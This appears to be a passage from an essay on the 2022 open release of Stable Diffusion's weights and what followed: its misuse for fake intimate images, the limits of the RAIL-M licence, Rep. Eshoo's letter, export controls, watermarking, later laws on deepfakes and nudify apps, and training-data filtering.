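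The company can still change such a service for everyone at once, and Apple could threaten that company. A closed service also keeps records that investigators might use. IWF analysts saw offenders warn each other that using cloud services such as Grok could get them identified, and some forums banned members who tried to use them. These dark-web communities care a great deal about anonymity, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how others behave, such as teenagers who use "nudify" apps on photographs of classmates. Those apps are hard to classify as open or closed, since anyone can put an open model on a server and sell access to it.

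In issue 304, Clark thought there were reasonable safety arguments for both controlled access and open release. Developers who control access can limit harms they foresee, while an open release might protect people by making them familiar with the models. Familiarity could help with the loss of shared reality that Clark feared, because people who know how easy it is to fake a picture are harder to fool. It does much less for someone depicted in a fake sexual image, which can humiliate them even if every viewer knows it is fake.

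The case for release is stronger in research. Thiel could search LAION-5B because its creators had published it, whereas OpenAI kept DALL-E 2's training data private. Comparing Stable Diffusion's gender bias with its training pictures also required open data. Clark was therefore right to expect, in issue 300, that release would produce better evidence, although much of that evidence came from harm that nobody could any longer undo.

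Most creative use also appears to be harmless. About 93% of the Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues labelled did not depict an identifiable person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), which is mainly about abuse on Civitai, still credits fine-tuning with "unprecedented creative opportunities". But the benefits to many hobbyists don't make up for the harm to the women and children in the other pictures, who never agreed to the risk.

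Stability AI could have avoided some of this harm without keeping the weights private. If it had filtered the training data in August as strictly as it did in November, researchers and artists would still have had a model to study and adapt, though one worse at drawing people. Determined users could have restored some of what was missing by fine-tuning, but everyone else would have started with a less harmful model.

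## What could governments and developers still do once the weights were public?

Stability AI could not recall the weights after 22 August 2022, but it had attached a licence that forbade certain uses. A month later a member of Congress asked the White House to consider export controls. In October Import AI covered proposals by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, for dealing with the next generation of deepfakes.

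### The licence

The CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence ends with a list of uses that the user agrees to avoid. Rombach and Esser ruled out breaking the law with the model, exploiting or harming minors, spreading falsehoods to hurt someone, and defaming or harassing people. They also ruled out medical advice, fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, and predicting who will commit a crime. Clark's summary in issue 301 included violence, which the list doesn't mention by name. The list doesn't mention fake nudes of adults either, though the clauses on harassment and harmful falsehoods probably cover them.

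The licence's terms are meant to bind later users too. Anyone who passes on the model, or an altered version of it, must include a copy of the licence and put the same restrictions in their agreement with the next user. Running the model as a web service counts as passing it on. So if a studio fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and another company builds an app on the result, the app's customers should still be bound by the original restrictions.

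The licence also lets the licensor restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Neither clause has much effect on weights stored on someone's own computer, with no connection to the licensor. Many users preferred the older versions to the filtered Stable Diffusion 2 and kept them. The copyright permission is irrevocable, so Stability AI could not withdraw it from people who followed the terms.

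Clark called enforcement "the million dollar question" and wondered how anyone would "bring the hammer down" on a person who abused the model. CSET also expected enforcement to be difficult. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) examined a related licence from the research project BigScience, and the clauses he quoted are also in Stable Diffusion's. They require a distributor to make the restrictions enforceable but don't specify who may enforce them, or whether anyone must. If a company improved a published model and a stranger used the company's version to harass somebody, Mitchell couldn't tell whether the victim or the original developers could sue the harasser, or whether the company had to. He thought a stronger licence could settle this by letting victims sue and requiring distributors to report suspected violations.

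Clearer wording would not be enough if the developer has no legal right to license. A copyright licence works because copying a protected work without permission is unlawful. If copyright covers the weights, the owner can sue a person who breaks the terms even if the two have never dealt with each other. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argued that copyright probably doesn't cover weights, because they can be seen as purely functional. The developer would then have to rely on a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who copies the file from a friend may have agreed to nothing. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright doesn't protect. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (August 2026)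 still found no settled precedent on whether anyone can own copyright in weights.

Nobody seems to have tested the licence terms in court. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over them, although they thought fake intimate images made with Stable Diffusion would be a perfect test case. Developers had suspended some accounts, but a person running downloaded weights has no account to suspend. In July 2026, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* still described RAIL licences as untested and without legal precedents.

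Developers kept using licences that restrict users' behaviour anyway. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and about 12% of those came with behavioural restrictions. The study called tools for tracking whether users obey these restrictions "severely lacking", since a scanner may detect that a product contains a certain model but can't easily detect how people use it.

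Developers also often fail to pass a model's licence restrictions on to the final user. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into the applications that developers built with them. In 35.5% of cases, the developer released the application under permissive terms that dropped the model's restrictions. Many of these developers may not have read the licence, and their users would have no reason to know it existed.

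A licence can still affect behaviour without a lawsuit. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) noted that an unenforced policy may encourage responsible use, and Mitchell thought a credible threat deters people who read the terms and can be found. Companies with legal departments fit that description much better than anonymous users with gaming graphics cards.

### Eshoo's letter

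Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the head of the White House science office in September 2022. She had "grave concerns" about what she called the unsafe release of Stable Diffusion, and urged them to use any powers they had, including export controls, against it and similar releases. She also asked which further powers they might need.

Her evidence came from the first month. People had used the model to make pictures of violently beaten Asian women and posted them in chat rooms, and several threads on the message board 4chan shared pornography made with it, some showing real people. She thought users were probably also making sexual images of minors on their own computers, where nobody could count them. She quoted a message in which Mostaque told users who wanted offensive pictures to make them on their own graphics cards once the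 model was released.

Eshoo accused the company of taking "no discernable steps" against misuse before the release. This was too strong, because her own letter mentions the licence and the image filter. Her better point was that users could easily remove the filter. She praised Stability AI's aim of democratising AI and did not object to wide access itself. She compared the technology to nuclear materials and information, which governments control as "dual-use" goods because they can produce energy or atrocities. In October she sent a second letter, about AI and biological risks. DataGuidance reported that it also used Stable Diffusion as an example of a model released without proper safeguards.

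In issue 304, Clark read the letter as a sign of an "AI culture war" between people who wanted to release models slowly through controlled services and people who wanted to publish the weights and "ride the proverbial lightning". He saw reasonable safety arguments on both sides but worried that both were gaining money and followers. He did not discuss whether export controls would work. In issue 307, he put Stability AI at one extreme of this debate and thought the letter showed that politicians had noticed it. A reply from the other side, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), had already appeared on 10 October.

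### Controlling a file that people already have

An export control requires a sender to get permission before sending something abroad. This can work for computer chips, which come from a few factories and have to be shipped. In issue 301, which also covered Stable Diffusion's public release, Clark reported that the US had stopped Nvidia from selling China its A100 chips, the type used to train the model. A shortage of A100s can slow the training of the next model, but it has little effect on copies of a finished one, which people can run on a single gaming card.

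By the time Eshoo wrote, anyone in the world could have downloaded the weights and passed them on. American export rules also generally exclude software and technology that are freely available to the public. A control on future releases avoids these problems because the developer still has the only copy and a government can tell it to wait. Even then, an American rule might not have been enough to control Stable Diffusion's release, since Stability AI was in London and some of the model's designers were in Munich, although they trained it on computers rented from Amazon.

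In November 2022, Stanford HAI's *Law, Policy, & AI Update* (2022) relayed reports that the Biden administration might limit exports of some AI software. The first full government answer on open weights came in July 2024 from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. After NTIA reviewed 332 public comments, its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for later models. The department's fact sheet, NTIA (2024), summarized the advice as monitoring risks without restricting current models.

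Developers can't take back released weights, so NTIA concluded that restrictions work best before a capability first appears in an open model. It advised the government to track the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open one matching it. Estimates put that gap at three to seven months for most recent models, which leaves officials very little time to notice a danger, agree on a rule and bring it into force.

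NTIA's advice was also aimed at much larger models than Stable Diffusion, because the definition it had to use covers models with at least tens of billions of weights. Stable Diffusion's 4.2-gigabyte file, at four bytes per weight, holds only about one billion. But size is a poor guide to harms such as deepfakes. NTIA noted that many image and video models are small and that people can make a deepfake video on a personal computer.

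In January 2025 the Commerce Department did impose export controls on weights, but only on those of closed models. The BIS, its export-control bureau, created a new category for them, which, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirmed that weights freely available to the public were exempt. Stable Diffusion would have been far below the threshold anyway. An A100 can do at most about $3.12\times10^{14}$ operations a second at the precision usual in training, so the 150,000 processor-hours on the model card come to no more than

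$$150{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 3.12\times10^{14} \approx 1.7\times10^{23}\ \text{operations},$$

about one six-hundredth of the limit. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

The next attempt affected Clark's own company, Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told it that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four members of Congress from both parties questioned the decision in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They understood that the department had used an "is informed" notice, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company without a general rule. Among other things, they asked whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted.

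Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls at the end of the month. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic then restored worldwide access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

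The department could switch the controls on and off within three weeks because Anthropic had kept the weights on servers it controlled. The department could not have done this with a model that people had already downloaded. Controlling only closed models may push some users towards open ones, much as Clark had expected restrictions to do. American companies such as Amazon were still publishing weights in December 2026.

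### Helping people recognise fakes

Horvitz worried that deepfakes would soon be able to hold a conversation, and that propagandists would combine them with staged real events to make false histories convincing. His remedies, as Clark listed them in issue 305, included more money for journalism and media literacy, tools to detect fakes, records of where a picture came from, watermarks, regulation, and having people test systems by trying to misuse them.

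Stable Diffusion's public release already included an invisible watermark, which Rombach and Esser added so that people could identify its pictures as machine-made. But they put it in the script that runs the model, alongside the image filter, and the weights work without either, so a user who writes a different script gets unmarked pictures. Provenance records avoid this weakness when a camera or a news agency signs its genuine pictures, because they don't depend on forgers' cooperation. Viewers still can't be sure about the many genuine pictures that nobody signed.

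California's AI Transparency Act of 2024, as Henderson and Lemley described it, obliges developers to put hidden markings in AI-generated content and to require their licensees to do the same. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled the marking, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revoking a licence doesn't delete the model from the licensee's computer, so enforcement again depends on finding the licensee and being able to sue.

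Clark called Horvitz's proposals "nice, viable technocrat solutions" but suspected that deepfakes would spread even if governments adopted all of them. He thought people were already retreating into fantasies of their own choosing, for cultural reasons older than the technology, and might knowingly interact with fakes. If so, they would learn nothing from a label. This is a good objection to relying on labels, but it is weaker in places such as newsrooms and courts, where people want to know whether a picture is genuine. It is also a weak objection to regulation, because governments can punish the maker of a picture whatever its viewers believe.

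The same issue covered the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out protections such as safe systems and freedom from algorithmic discrimination. Clark thought its importance would depend on whether federal agencies and outside developers followed it. Stanford HAI noted that the blueprint was not binding on its own.

### Laws on pictures, apps and tools

Later laws mostly concern what people do with image models. This fits Henderson and Lemley's advice that legislators should separate good uses from bad ones, rather than developers doing so through private terms. Focusing on use also let prosecutors pursue people without first settling who owns the weights. In August 2024, for example, San Francisco's city attorney used California's law against unfair business practices to sue the operators of websites that made fake intimate images with altered open models.

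The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required websites that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act also covers threats to publish, but someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate and keeps it private does not commit its main offence.

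The European Union targeted apps with a ban on AI "nudification" systems, which also covers AI-generated child abuse material. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had applied since the 2nd of that month. Legislators added it to the EU's AI Act, which mainly covers companies and other professional users and generally exempts individuals' purely personal use. The ban can remove an easy service from the market, but someone who already has the 2022 weights doesn't need that service.

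British law covers more of what people do in private. Making or possessing a realistic fake photograph of child abuse has been a crime there since the 1990s, whether or not anyone shares it. In 2025 Parliament also made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced that February, adds an offence of possessing, making or supplying a tool "made or adapted" to generate child abuse images. Those words would cover a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned for this purpose, and probably a small add-on file that did the same. They would not normally cover the original weights, which have many lawful uses.

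American courts may protect more of what happens in private. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children. The following year a judge dismissed the charge of possessing them at home, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision about private possession of obscene material, but let the other charges stand. The government appealed the dismissal. Even where possession is clearly illegal, the police need a reason to search a particular computer, and often get one only when its owner shares something.

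Hosting sites can act without identifying each user. In May 2025 Civitai stopped hosting models that depict real people, under pressure from payment companies and with new laws in mind. This made such models harder to find for anyone who hadn't already downloaded them, but they could still train one from a few photographs.

### Leaving things out of the training data

Developers can also limit what a private copy can do, but only before they publish the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, trained the models from scratch, and then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training,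 and the filtering did not visibly harm unrelated abilities.

The models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. This seriously limits filtering for image models, because a user can start from an existing photograph of the victim. Teaching a model a face also takes far less training than teaching it a field of biology. Filtering is more promising against content that requires broad knowledge, such as sexual anatomy.
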